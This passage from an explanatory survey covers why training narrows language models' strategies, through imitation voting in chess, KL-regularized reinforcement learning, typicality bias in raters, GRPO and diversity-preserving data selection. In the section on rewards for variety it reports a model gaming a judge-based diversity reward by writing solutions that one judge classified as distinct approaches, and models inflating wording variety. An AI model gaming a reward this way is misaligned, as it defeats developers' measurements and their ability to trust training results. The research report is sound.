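Suppose two moves are equally good, and the players choose the first 55% of the time and the second 45%. The vote keeps only the first. The average reward stays the same, so a test of playing strength would not detect the loss of the second move.

The table shows what happens between these extremes, treating each move as a single choice.

| Temperature | Best move, first example | Less common good move, second example |
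|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 |

A temperature of 0.2 removes most of the mistakes and still leaves the second good move a fair chance. This works because the gap in popularity between the good moves in the second example is much smaller than the gap between the best move and the mistakes in the first. But temperature acts only on popularity, so if 10% of players chose a good but unusual move and 20% made one particular mistake, lowering the temperature would remove the good move faster than the mistake.

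Two further proofs in the paper avoid this problem by assuming that a player who knows the best moves chooses evenly among them, although real players have favourites. Under this assumption, the best moves tie and the vote keeps them all. One proof concerns a single player who usually plays a best move but sometimes picks a move at random. The other concerns specialists, each of whom plays perfectly in some positions and randomly in the rest.

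The proof about specialists also shows that a minority of players can decide the vote. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, one of them best, and only one player in ten knows it. If the other nine choose at random, the best move has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30 = 0.13 in the mixture, and every other move has 0.03, so one player's knowledge is enough to make the best move the most likely. But if two of the other nine shared a favourite mistake, that mistake would become the most likely move.

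### Models that beat their players

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on a dataset of about a billion games played from January to October 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. They trained models with 50 million parameters only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

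To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on its players.

In 100 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, lowering the first model's temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, but by much more in a few positions. This fits the idea of a vote, since weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same position.

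The comparison with the players' ratings is good evidence that the models outperformed the people they imitated, but it doesn't separate the possible sources of improvement. The experiment doesn't show that the votes have to come from different people. One player who blunders at random also produces scattered mistakes, and the proof about a single noisy player shows that this can be enough. Low temperature also removes some of the model's own slips, such as illegal moves, and the model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

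### Did the third pool lack diversity?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its players' moves were less varied. They think a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not play like one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. Stronger players may miss the same things, and a vote can't correct mistakes they share.

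To check this, they sampled a million games from each pool and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. This left 2,681 positions for the pool rated up to 1000, 3,037 for the pool up to 1300 and 3,169 for the pool up to 1500. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves and divided it by its largest possible value, the logarithm of the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. Average entropy was lower in pools with higher rating caps, as they had predicted.

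This is only weak evidence for the explanation. There are three pools, and they differ in skill as well as variety, so anything else that changes with skill could be responsible. All three models also seem to have ended up near a rating of 1500, which may be about the limit for a small model that plays from text alone. A better test would keep the players' ratings fixed, vary how many of them supplied the games, and train each model on the same number of games.

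The entropy score also counts mistakes and good alternatives in the same way. With 30 legal moves, the three players in the first example above score 0.39, while the players who split 55 to 45 between two good moves score 0.20. Weak players' moves may vary mainly because they make more kinds of mistake. That variety is useful for a vote, but it doesn't mean that weak players know more strategies.

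The test also mostly leaves out the middle of the game, because after about move 16 most positions in the dataset occur only once until the endgame. When only one player reached a position, there is only one vote to count, so the model has to combine moves from similar positions, much as the robot policies had to when each observation came with a single action.

### Changing the number of demonstrators

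*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a controlled test, using simulated experts instead of chess players. The researchers took a network of real facts, replaced the names with fictional ones and gave each expert a partly wrong copy. They then generated short paragraphs from each expert's copy and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on those paragraphs.

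In the first experiment, every dataset had ten million paragraphs, regardless of how many experts wrote them. With 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts, as expected from the result about the plain mixture.

This experiment kept the experts' skill and the amount of data the same, so it provides much stronger evidence than the chess comparison that adding demonstrators can cause the improvement. But the errors were independent by design, which favours voting. The experiment also didn't involve alternative strategies that a model could lose. Some questions had several correct answers, but the test accepted any of them, so a model that always gave the same one would get full marks.

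A vote gives every demonstrator equal weight. Giving better ones more weight might help, but their skill can be hard to estimate when all of them are weak. Pan and colleagues' method estimated the share of good behaviour almost exactly for robot demonstrators of widely varying skill. When the true shares ranged from only 5% to 15%, its estimates were off by about 10 percentage points on most tasks, an error nearly as large as the shares themselves. A later stage of the method corrected most of the resulting mislabelled actions.

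### Gains that do not need a vote

The plain mixture can't beat its best member if every player is equally likely to supply the move in every position. Abreu and colleagues drop this assumption. If people mostly write about what they know, the data already favour the right expert for each question. Let g(a | x) be the probability that an example about x comes from expert a, and r_x(a) that expert's average reward on it. With two experts, a and b, the mixture can outperform both only if

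E[(r_x(a) − r_x(b)) (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0

In words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to supply more of the data about it.

Suppose one player finds a good move 90% of the time in openings and 50% in endgames, and another does the reverse. If a test covers both equally, each scores 70%. If each supplies 90% of the demonstrations in their stronger area, a model that imitates this mixture scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. This score is for sampling at temperature 1, where a good move that 45% of the players prefer keeps a 45% probability. A pool of specialists can therefore improve a model without lowering the temperature, the step that removes minority strategies.

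Abreu and colleagues tested this with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas. Accuracy fell when they wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) had already described voting and specialisation as ways for an imitator to outperform the people it imitates. Cunningham also saw a risk in fine-tuning on answers by paid raters. This fine-tuning improves most benchmark scores, but the model then predicts what those raters would write, and may make less use of what it learned from specialists. The Lichess pools are quite unlike a group of paid raters, since they contain anyone below a certain rating who happened to play.

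Cunningham distinguishes between a model that beats the best demonstrator overall and one that beats whichever demonstrator is best on each question. Voting and specialisation can achieve the first, but the second needs something more, such as combining what different demonstrators know.

Abreu and colleagues tested a simple way of combining experts' knowledge, using questions that needed two facts known to different experts. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born. The researchers trained a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on single facts and on up to 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts knew.

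With all 80,000, the model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with a baseline of 20%. Varying the wording of the single facts raised this to 37%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. The model could thus use the pool's knowledge to give some answers that no demonstrator could have given, but only when it had practice in combining facts.

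None of this shows a model inventing a new strategy. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", and Zhang and colleagues describe their result as the removal of errors, not as evidence of solutions beyond human experts. Voting can only select moves that have some probability in the mixture. If no player considers a plan, adding more players like them won't add that plan to the mixture.

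### Equally good moves in simpler games

In chess, it is usually hard to prove that two moves are equally good. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used tic-tac-toe and three variants, in which a program can find every best move. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on either one best move per position or all of them. Both kinds of dataset covered the same positions and had the same number of training examples. Each had a version with only the move and a version with written reasoning before it.

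They then sampled eight moves from each model in 200 positions per game, half of them new. The model that had learned one best move per position with reasoning almost always repeated a single move, even where others were just as good. The model that had learned all the best moves with reasoning was clearly more varied in all four games. It was about as accurate on the training positions, so the extra variety probably consists largely of good moves.

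This loss came from the data and was present before anyone lowered the temperature. Sha and colleagues compared the models' variety during training to the maximum possible at the same accuracy. They found that much of the loss was not needed for accuracy and happened early, before the models played well.

Showing the model all the best moves often made it less accurate in the version without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the variety of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, and the original model, before any fine-tuning, lost the most variety. The researchers suggest that a model starts with a slight preference for one move and strengthens it while explaining the choice.

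### Moves a model knows but does not play

A model that never plays a particular good move may have lost the ability to find it, or may still be able to find it but play something else. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Playing Dumb* using Maia-2, a single model that predicts a player's move given the player's rating. They picked positions where Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating but finds the best move at a higher one.

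Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with an average accuracy of about 96%. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating of the players the model was imitating. The model represented threats equally well when it was imitating players who overlooked them.

Next, they used the best moves as targets to retrain only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. On positions held out from training, the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The training supplied the best moves, so this improvement didn't come from a vote. The result also doesn't show what a model could learn from weak players alone, since Maia-2 had learned from strong ones too.

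The result suggests that a strategy missing from a model's output can still be recoverable. Maia-2 is a favourable case, though, because only the rating in its input changes and its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning on a narrow pool changes the weights, and may damage the model's ability to carry out the missing strategy.

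## What preference tuning and reinforcement learning do to the remaining strategies

Developers usually train a model further after supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning reward good outputs instead of giving the model examples to copy, so in principle they could revive a strategy that no demonstrator used. But they can do this only if the model still produces the strategy, which fine-tuning on a narrow pool makes less likely. In the Olmo 3 models, preference tuning removed more variety and reinforcement learning restored almost none.

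### What the objective preserves

In these stages, the model generates an output y and receives a reward R(y). In mathematics, the reward is typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In preference tuning, it often comes from a separate model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Many methods also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was at the end of fine-tuning. Training then tries to maximise

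E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over the model's own outputs and β sets the strength of the penalty. Collecting the terms turns this into β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), with

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. For any two outputs, the best policy therefore satisfies

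π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

If both outputs are correct solutions with the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as it was after fine-tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this holds for every β, so weakening the penalty does not make a rare strategy more likely relative to a common one with the same reward.

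Suppose 68% of a fine-tuned model's correct solutions to the circle problem use the circle, 18% use the discriminant and 14% use symmetry. Ideal training with a small β removes nearly all the wrong answers and leaves these percentages unchanged. A strategy used in one in a thousand correct solutions is still used in one in a thousand after training, and a strategy with zero probability under π_ref still has zero probability under π\*.

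The proportions among all attempts, including failed ones, can still shift. Fine-tuning gives a model practice in the demonstrated strategies, so the model may carry out the others less reliably. If 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14 are shares of attempts, and the circle succeeds 90% of the time and the others 50%, ideal training moves the shares to 0.79, 0.12 and 0.09.

### Small differences in reward

Rewards learned from people's preferences are rarely exactly equal, and the formula magnifies small differences. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by exp(100), or about 10⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore argue that the collapse comes from the objective itself, and that better optimisation would only bring the policy closer to it. With a weak penalty, the best policy usually concentrates on one kind of output, either because its reward is slightly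 higher or because the reference model already favoured it.

At β = 0.001, adding a bonus of 0.001 × ln(0.68/0.14), or about 0.0016, to the reward for symmetry would make it as likely as the circle. GX-Chen and colleagues base a training method on bonuses of this kind.

Another idea is to reverse the penalty to KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows without limit as the model drops something the reference model does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, call the choice of penalty a neglected key to reducing diversity collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues consider it secondary. They derive the best policy under the reversed penalty as

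π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with equal rewards again keep their old ratio, so reversing the penalty would not promote a rare strategy either. It does protect a strategy with a slightly lower reward. If two strategies start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 less, that one keeps a probability of about 0.5% at β = 0.001, while the usual penalty leaves it essentially none.

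### How training can widen the gap

The formulas describe the result of perfect training, but real training proceeds in steps and may stop before reaching it. In a model with one score per strategy, like the one used earlier for imitation, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to strategy i's score is π_i(R_i − R̄), where R̄ is the average reward.

Suppose the model uses the circle correctly in 50% of its attempts, uses symmetry correctly in 10% and gets the other 40% wrong. R̄ is then 0.6. At a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the circle's score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and symmetry's by only 0.04. Both earn the same reward, but the circle's score rises more because the model uses it more often. If small steps continue without a penalty until only 5% of attempts are wrong, the circle reaches about 89% and symmetry drops to 6%. The ideal policy would use the circle 83% of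 the time and symmetry 17%.

A penalty pulls the proportions back, but only weakly when β is small. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and describes the penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several solutions to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If all the solutions succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

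With groups of eight, a strategy with a probability of 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups. If no other strategy solves the problem, the other 92% contain no successes. When a group contains a single success, training reinforces it strongly, because its adjusted reward is 2.6 and each failure's is −0.4. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites research that attributes lost coverage partly to rare successes missing from small groups, and partly to a winner-take-all effect that favours outputs that were already likely under the base model.

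Demonstrations can make this problem worse by making a model's mistakes more uniform. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) fine-tuned a model on 1,200 demonstrations and then applied 60 steps of GRPO. GRPO added 0.22 percentage points on familiar problems, which could be due to chance, and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. Most of the remaining errors after fine-tuning were identical across samples, which probably left GRPO with few differences to learn from. The experiment was very small (the computing cost $8.69), and the fine-tuned model had already nearly solved the benchmark, so there was also little left to gain.

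### Do raters prefer familiar answers?

A rival explanation puts the cause in the preference data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. They call this typicality bias and use the base model's probability as a measure of how typical a text is. The reward then becomes

R(y) = R_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

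where R_true is the real quality of the output and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the best policy gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(R_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Tuning now raises the old probabilities of equally good answers to a power above one. If α equals β, the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14 become about 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 after squaring and dividing by the sum. The chance that sixteen correct solutions include at least one symmetry argument drops from 0.91 to 0.46, even though the raters had no objection to symmetry and only slightly preferred the circle.

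This explanation depends on both the KL formula and the bias. Typicality is one reason equally good answers might earn unequal rewards, and the weak KL penalty then magnifies the difference. Hiring more raters would not remove the bias if they also prefer typical answers. Skobelev and Fithian note that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve this bias, because it is part of what people prefer.

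*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measures how typical each response is by its average log-probability per token under two large base models. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with α estimated at 0.57 under one base model and 0.65 under the other (standard errors of about 0.07). Moving a response from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its predicted chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

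They also tested five base models on four preference datasets. The base models assigned a higher probability to the response people preferred in about 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. Guessing would give 50%.

These results show that preferred text tends to be more typical, but they don't isolate a preference for familiarity. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, completeness or organisation, and a base model may give higher probabilities to clear writing. The second test doesn't match the responses on correctness either. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they come from per-token averages, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response. They support a positive α but don't show how large the power is in practice.

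Whether the bias applies to strategies is also uncertain. A symmetry argument in ordinary mathematical prose might look more typical, token by token, than an awkwardly written circle argument. And typicality bias can't explain a loss of strategies when a program checks the final answer, because no rater is involved.

When preference tuning follows narrow demonstrations, the raters' sense of what is familiar probably resembles the base model more than the fine-tuned one. Suppose fine-tuning moved the base model's proportions from 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, as in the earlier example, to 0.68, 0.18 and 0.14. If α equals β, the best policy's proportions are the normalized product of the two sets, about 0.81, 0.13 and 0.07. The raters still strengthen the dominant strategy, but less than squaring the fine-tuned proportions would. If the demonstrators had used an unusual strategy, the raters could pull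 the model back towards a common one.

### The effect of chat templates

Some of the variety that seems lost may still be in the model's weights. Chat models usually receive messages in a template, a fixed layout with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template. The tasks included answering everyday questions, completing stories and inventing news items.

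Answers were more varied without the chat template in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 for stories. On one story dataset, removing the template raised the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only modestly, and answers to prompts with plain speaker labels were still less varied than answers to the bare instruction. With the template, the models' next-token predictions were also concentrated on fewer tokens near the start of an answer, where the choice of strategy often happens. Raising the temperature did not remove the difference.

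If every demonstration uses the same template, the template may become a cue for the demonstrated behaviour. Removing it makes the prompt less similar to those in training, so by the earlier formula for learning on one prompt and testing on another, the model may keep more of its old probabilities.

Yun, An and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same instruction data with and without the template. The version without it gave more varied answers on eight of nine tasks. Since the demonstrations were the same, this effect is separate from the choice of demonstrators. Making plain text a third of the training data helped only a little.

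Variety in stories and news topics differs from variety in solution methods, and some of the extra variety could come from answers that follow the instruction less closely. Using the same format in training and in use was important for grade-school mathematics and for following precise instructions. Dropping the template is a useful test of whether variety remains, but it could reduce accuracy on the problems where strategies matter most.

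### More problems solved with fewer approaches

Lee and colleagues directly measured how reinforcement learning changes a model's strategies. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on MATH for 100 steps, using GRPO with eight solutions per problem and β = 0.001. They did no supervised fine-tuning first, so a demonstrator pool could not have caused the changes they saw.

They measured accuracy on OlympiadBench and coverage at 16 (the expected number of different approaches among sixteen correct solutions) on 150 MATH problems with several workable approaches. The table also includes three methods that add a reward for variety. DQO rewards differences in embeddings, and the two versions of DIVER reward differences in wording or in equations.

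| Training | 3B, pass@1 | 3B, pass@32 | 3B, approaches | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@32 | 7B, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 63.9% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 66.2% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, wording | 28.2% | 65.9% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 72.2% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 66.7% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 71.1% | 1.57 |

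GRPO made both models much more accurate and reduced the number of approaches. The fall in the 3B model is larger than chance variation between training runs, since three repetitions gave an average of 1.71 with a standard deviation of 0.09. The number also fell, from 2.13 to 1.79, when Claude Sonnet 5 served as a second judge. In a 200-step run, coverage fell further, to 1.45.

Coverage includes only correct solutions, and every correct solution earned the same reward. Under the ideal policy, the proportions among those solutions would not have changed and coverage would have stayed at 2.30. Coverage fell, so training must have favoured some correct approaches over others, as happens in the toy model. Neither the removal of mistakes nor the reference model's preferences alone can explain the fall.

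On each of the 150 problems, the base 3B model and every trained version of it produced at least 16 correct solutions out of 64, so the set leaves out the hardest problems. The gains in pass@32 come from a different set of problems, so they don't show that losing approaches was harmless.

Li, Zhou and colleagues say that pass@k often falls after reinforcement learning, and *What Outcome RL Buys* cites studies in which the base model overtakes the trained one when k is large. Lee and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, which may be too few for the base model to catch up.

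### Rewards for variety

The extra rewards did not restore the lost approaches. In the 3B model, two of the three methods did slightly better than GRPO in the first run, but over three repetitions the results of all three overlapped with GRPO's. In the 7B model, all three kept fewer approaches than GRPO did.

The DIVER models did become more varied in the ways that earned a reward. Lee and colleagues found that 80.6% of the rise in varied wording between steps 25 and 100 came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach. A model can earn this reward by writing the circle argument in several ways, which is easier than learning to use the discriminant. This result agrees with their tests of diversity scores, in which the scores failed to distinguish paraphrases from different methods.

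They then rewarded differences in approach directly. A judge, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, grouped the correct solutions to each problem by approach, and each solution in a group of size n received a bonus of 1/√n. Eight solutions with the same approach would receive 8/√8, or about 2.8, in total, while two groups of four would receive 4. The bonus therefore favours an even spread over several approaches. One other version used a smoothed form of this bonus, and another used a bonus of 1/n.

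All three versions left the 3B model with fewer approaches than GRPO alone did, between 1.43 and 1.50 as counted by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. With the 1/√n bonus, coverage fell 38% from the base model's level by GPT-5.2's count, but only 18% by the count of the Qwen judge that gave the rewards. GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than the Qwen judge before training and fewer afterwards, so the model had evidently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge in particular would classify as different approaches.

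Pass@1 was slightly higher than with GRPO, so accuracy was not the problem. Lee and colleagues tried judge-based rewards at only one model size, and a stronger judge or several judges might be harder to exploit. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a judge good enough to measure approaches may fail as a source of rewards.

### An early loss in vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO and sampled ten responses per question throughout training. The embedding distance between the reasoning in these responses fell sharply within the first 20 steps, when the models had seen little of the training data. Their reasoning stayed within a narrow range for most of the remaining training.

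The researchers also compared four published models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models. The trained models were more accurate with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when both were allowed up to four attempts. In one geometry example, the trained model kept setting up equations and making errors, while the base model reached the answer with a simpler method based on checking. In another example, the trained model counted many objects one by one, while the base model used elimination.

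The examples make it plausible that the models really lost strategies, but the researchers chose those examples from cases where the trained model failed. Some of the early drop may also come from the models learning the required format and making fewer mistakes.

### When reinforcement learning finds a new strategy

Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it already does. *What Outcome RL Buys* cites a finding that problems solved only by the trained model made up between 0% and 1% of two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that starting a response with a short cue, such as "Alright" for Qwen3, recovers much of the benefit of training. These findings suggest that training often makes existing abilities easier to reach.

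*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) provides the clearest opposing evidence. The researchers invented a symbolic language with known rewriting rules, so a program could check every step, and trained a small model from scratch on single-rule steps. The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, and received a reward only if its solution was correctly formatted and ended in the right symbol. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

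The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within sixteen attempts. It had learned to combine steps. For example, given one rule that turns "ae" into "c" and another that turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" into "a" in a single step, which it had never seen in its training data. At first, training mainly improved the single-rule steps. Combined steps started to spread after about 5,000 iterations and became more common than single-rule steps after about 12,500.

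This is consistent with the principle that a strategy has to appear before it can earn a reward. Most of the training problems were short enough for the old method, so the model could probably discover a useful combination on an easier problem and reuse it on a harder one. A complete solution may have almost no chance of appearing even when its parts appear often.

Imitating the model's own successful solutions worked less well. Progress was faster at first but then levelled off. A successful solution can contain an invalid step, which imitation also copies. GRPO learns from failures as well as successes. Suppose an invalid step appears in two of four successes and three of four failures. GRPO makes the step less likely because it is more common among the failures, while imitation still copies it from the two successes.

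The result also depended on whether the model had learned in pretraining to organise the single steps into useful procedures. In a further test, Abdulsalam and colleagues had Qwen3-4B simplify Boolean circuits (networks of logical operations). After GRPO, the model needed only sixteen attempts to find valid shortcuts that the original model rarely produced in 1,024, and it could use them with new variables.

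In both tests, the usual method was too long to earn the reward, so the model could earn it only by finding another method. In the circle problem, the circle argument already earns full marks, so the model can be rewarded without finding another. Reinforcement learning may therefore be better at replacing a strategy that fails than at keeping several that work. A developer trying to recover a strategy the demonstrators left out would need problems where the demonstrators' strategies fail and the model can build the missing one in stages.

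The models in these experiments are small, and most trained only briefly. In May 2026, an internal model at OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Smithsonian Magazine reports that for about 80 years, most mathematicians had assumed that Erdős was right and that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best. The model found arrangements with more of these pairs. A system may have a strong default method for routine problems and still find an unusual one when a hard problem requires it, so the losses in small models are no reason to think that the strongest systems cannot find new methods.

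## Ways to keep alternative strategies

A developer can change the demonstrations, the training procedure, or how people use the finished model. New demonstrations are the most direct way to teach a strategy the base model never learned. Changes to the training procedure mostly protect what the model has already learned, and a good prompt can bring out strategies the model still has but rarely uses.

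### Selecting solutions that differ

Ju and colleagues found only one strategy for 58% of the problems in their dataset. All the solutions came from one teacher, and picking more of them at random for training would mostly have added repeats. To find solutions that used different strategies, they developed a measure called Reasoning Path Divergence.

A language model first reduces each solution to between three and five short steps that describe the method without the numbers. An embedding model then turns each step into a vector. If solution A has m steps and solution B has at least as many, the divergence is

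D(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ d(aᵢ, bⱼ)

where d is the cosine distance between step i of A and step j of B. In words, each step of the shorter solution is compared with its closest match in the longer one, and D is the average of those distances.

Suppose the discriminant solution to the circle problem has three steps: substitute to get a quadratic, require a non-negative discriminant, and bound the sum. The circle solution has four: draw the circle and the line, find the line's distance from the centre, compare it with the radius, and bound the sum. If the three discriminant steps are at hypothetical distances of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.02 from their closest matches in the circle solution, the divergence is 0.24. For a longer write-up of the discriminant argument, the distances might be 0.03, 0.04 and 0.02, giving a divergence of 0.03. The order of the steps doesn't affect the divergence, and neither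 does additional detail in the longer solution. But if the longer solution contains every step of the shorter one plus a new idea, the divergence doesn't reflect the new idea.

Ju and colleagues used several methods to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems, and a language-model judge decided whether the two used different strategies. The judge found different strategies in 53% of the pairs picked with the new measure, 40% of those picked with embeddings of the whole text and 27% of those picked at random. The 53% is probably too high, because the judge called 13 of 50 same-strategy pairs different in a separate check against human labels, and by the earlier estimate only 42% of the problems had a second strategy. Lee and colleagues later found that the measure is poor at telling two approaches from three.

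Another risk is that a search for unusual solutions could also collect unusual mistakes, because the dataset had no reference answers. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find the largest a for which ax = x³ + 1 has a real solution. One solution uses calculus and the other looks for a line that touches the curve. They are more different than 90% of pairs by the new measure, but near the middle by whole-text embeddings. However, the problem as printed has no answer, because this cubic equation has a real solution for every a. Both solutions stop at the point of contact, where a is about 1.89, even though x = 1 solves the equation for a = 2.

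### A test with 300 examples

Ju and colleagues chose problems by calculating each solution's average divergence from the other solutions to the same problem, then ranking problems by the highest such average. If fifteen solutions use the circle and one uses the discriminant, only 15 of the 120 pairs differ, so an average over all pairs would be low despite the exception. For each of the top 100 problems, they then picked three solutions, each time adding the one most different from those already chosen.

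They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on these 300 examples and on several other sets of the same size. The table shows results on the hardest problems in a MATH test set.

| Training examples | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.1% | 75.0% |
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
| 100 random problems, three selected solutions each | 50.9% | 77.4% |
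| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three selected solutions each | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Recording three random solutions per problem brought no benefit. Compared with this random set, selecting only the solutions raised pass@16 by 0.2 points, selecting only the problems raised it by 1.1, and selecting both raised it by 2.1. The choice of problem probably matters more because most problems have no second strategy to select. However, the selected problems were not tested with one solution each, so they may just be better training problems.

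The gain over one random solution per problem was 1.9 points, or two to three problems out of 134. It was 5.0 points on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and 1.6 points on OlympiadBench. No single result is convincing, but pass@16 also improved on all three tests with two other models, and with 3,000 examples instead of 300. Three solutions per problem worked slightly better than two, four or five.

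The model trained on selected solutions kept an advantage after reinforcement learning. It reached 82.1% pass@16 on the hard MATH problems, compared with 79.1% for the model trained on a single random solution per problem. Its pass@1 was also higher, at 61.2% compared with 56.7%.

It is less clear that the model kept more strategies. Compared with those of the model trained on single solutions, its correct solutions diverged slightly more on problems it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, but less on problems it solved more often. The selection takes little computing, about 1.7 seconds per solution, but it can choose only among strategies that the teacher used.

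### Fewer problems with more solutions

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* that the number of solutions per problem made little difference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 50 solutions from one teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and tested it on 256 competition problems.

| Training examples | Accuracy on one attempt | Majority vote over 64 |
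|---|---|---|
| 10 problems, five solutions each | 21.2% | 33.2% |
| 25 problems, two solutions each | 20.9% | 33.6% |
| 50 problems, one solution each | 19.3% | 33.6% |

They chose solutions for their correct answers without checking that the methods differed, so the five solutions to a problem may have shared one strategy. If so, the result agrees with the previous experiment, in which random solutions failed. They also didn't report pass@k, the metric that an additional strategy would be most likely to improve. The comparison does suggest that covering fewer problems does little harm at this scale, so part of a budget could go to second solutions.

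In the same study, mixing demonstrators may have lowered accuracy. Several former competition participants wrote solutions to the same 50 problems, in four successively revised versions. Models trained on these solved only 3.9% to 5.5% of the test problems on one attempt, which Du and colleagues suspect was partly due to inconsistent styles. When a language model edited the last version, accuracy rose from 4.5% to as much as 10.0%. But the edit also cut the solutions to less than half their length, and the human writers explored problems differently from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having several authors.

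### Sending different solutions to different models

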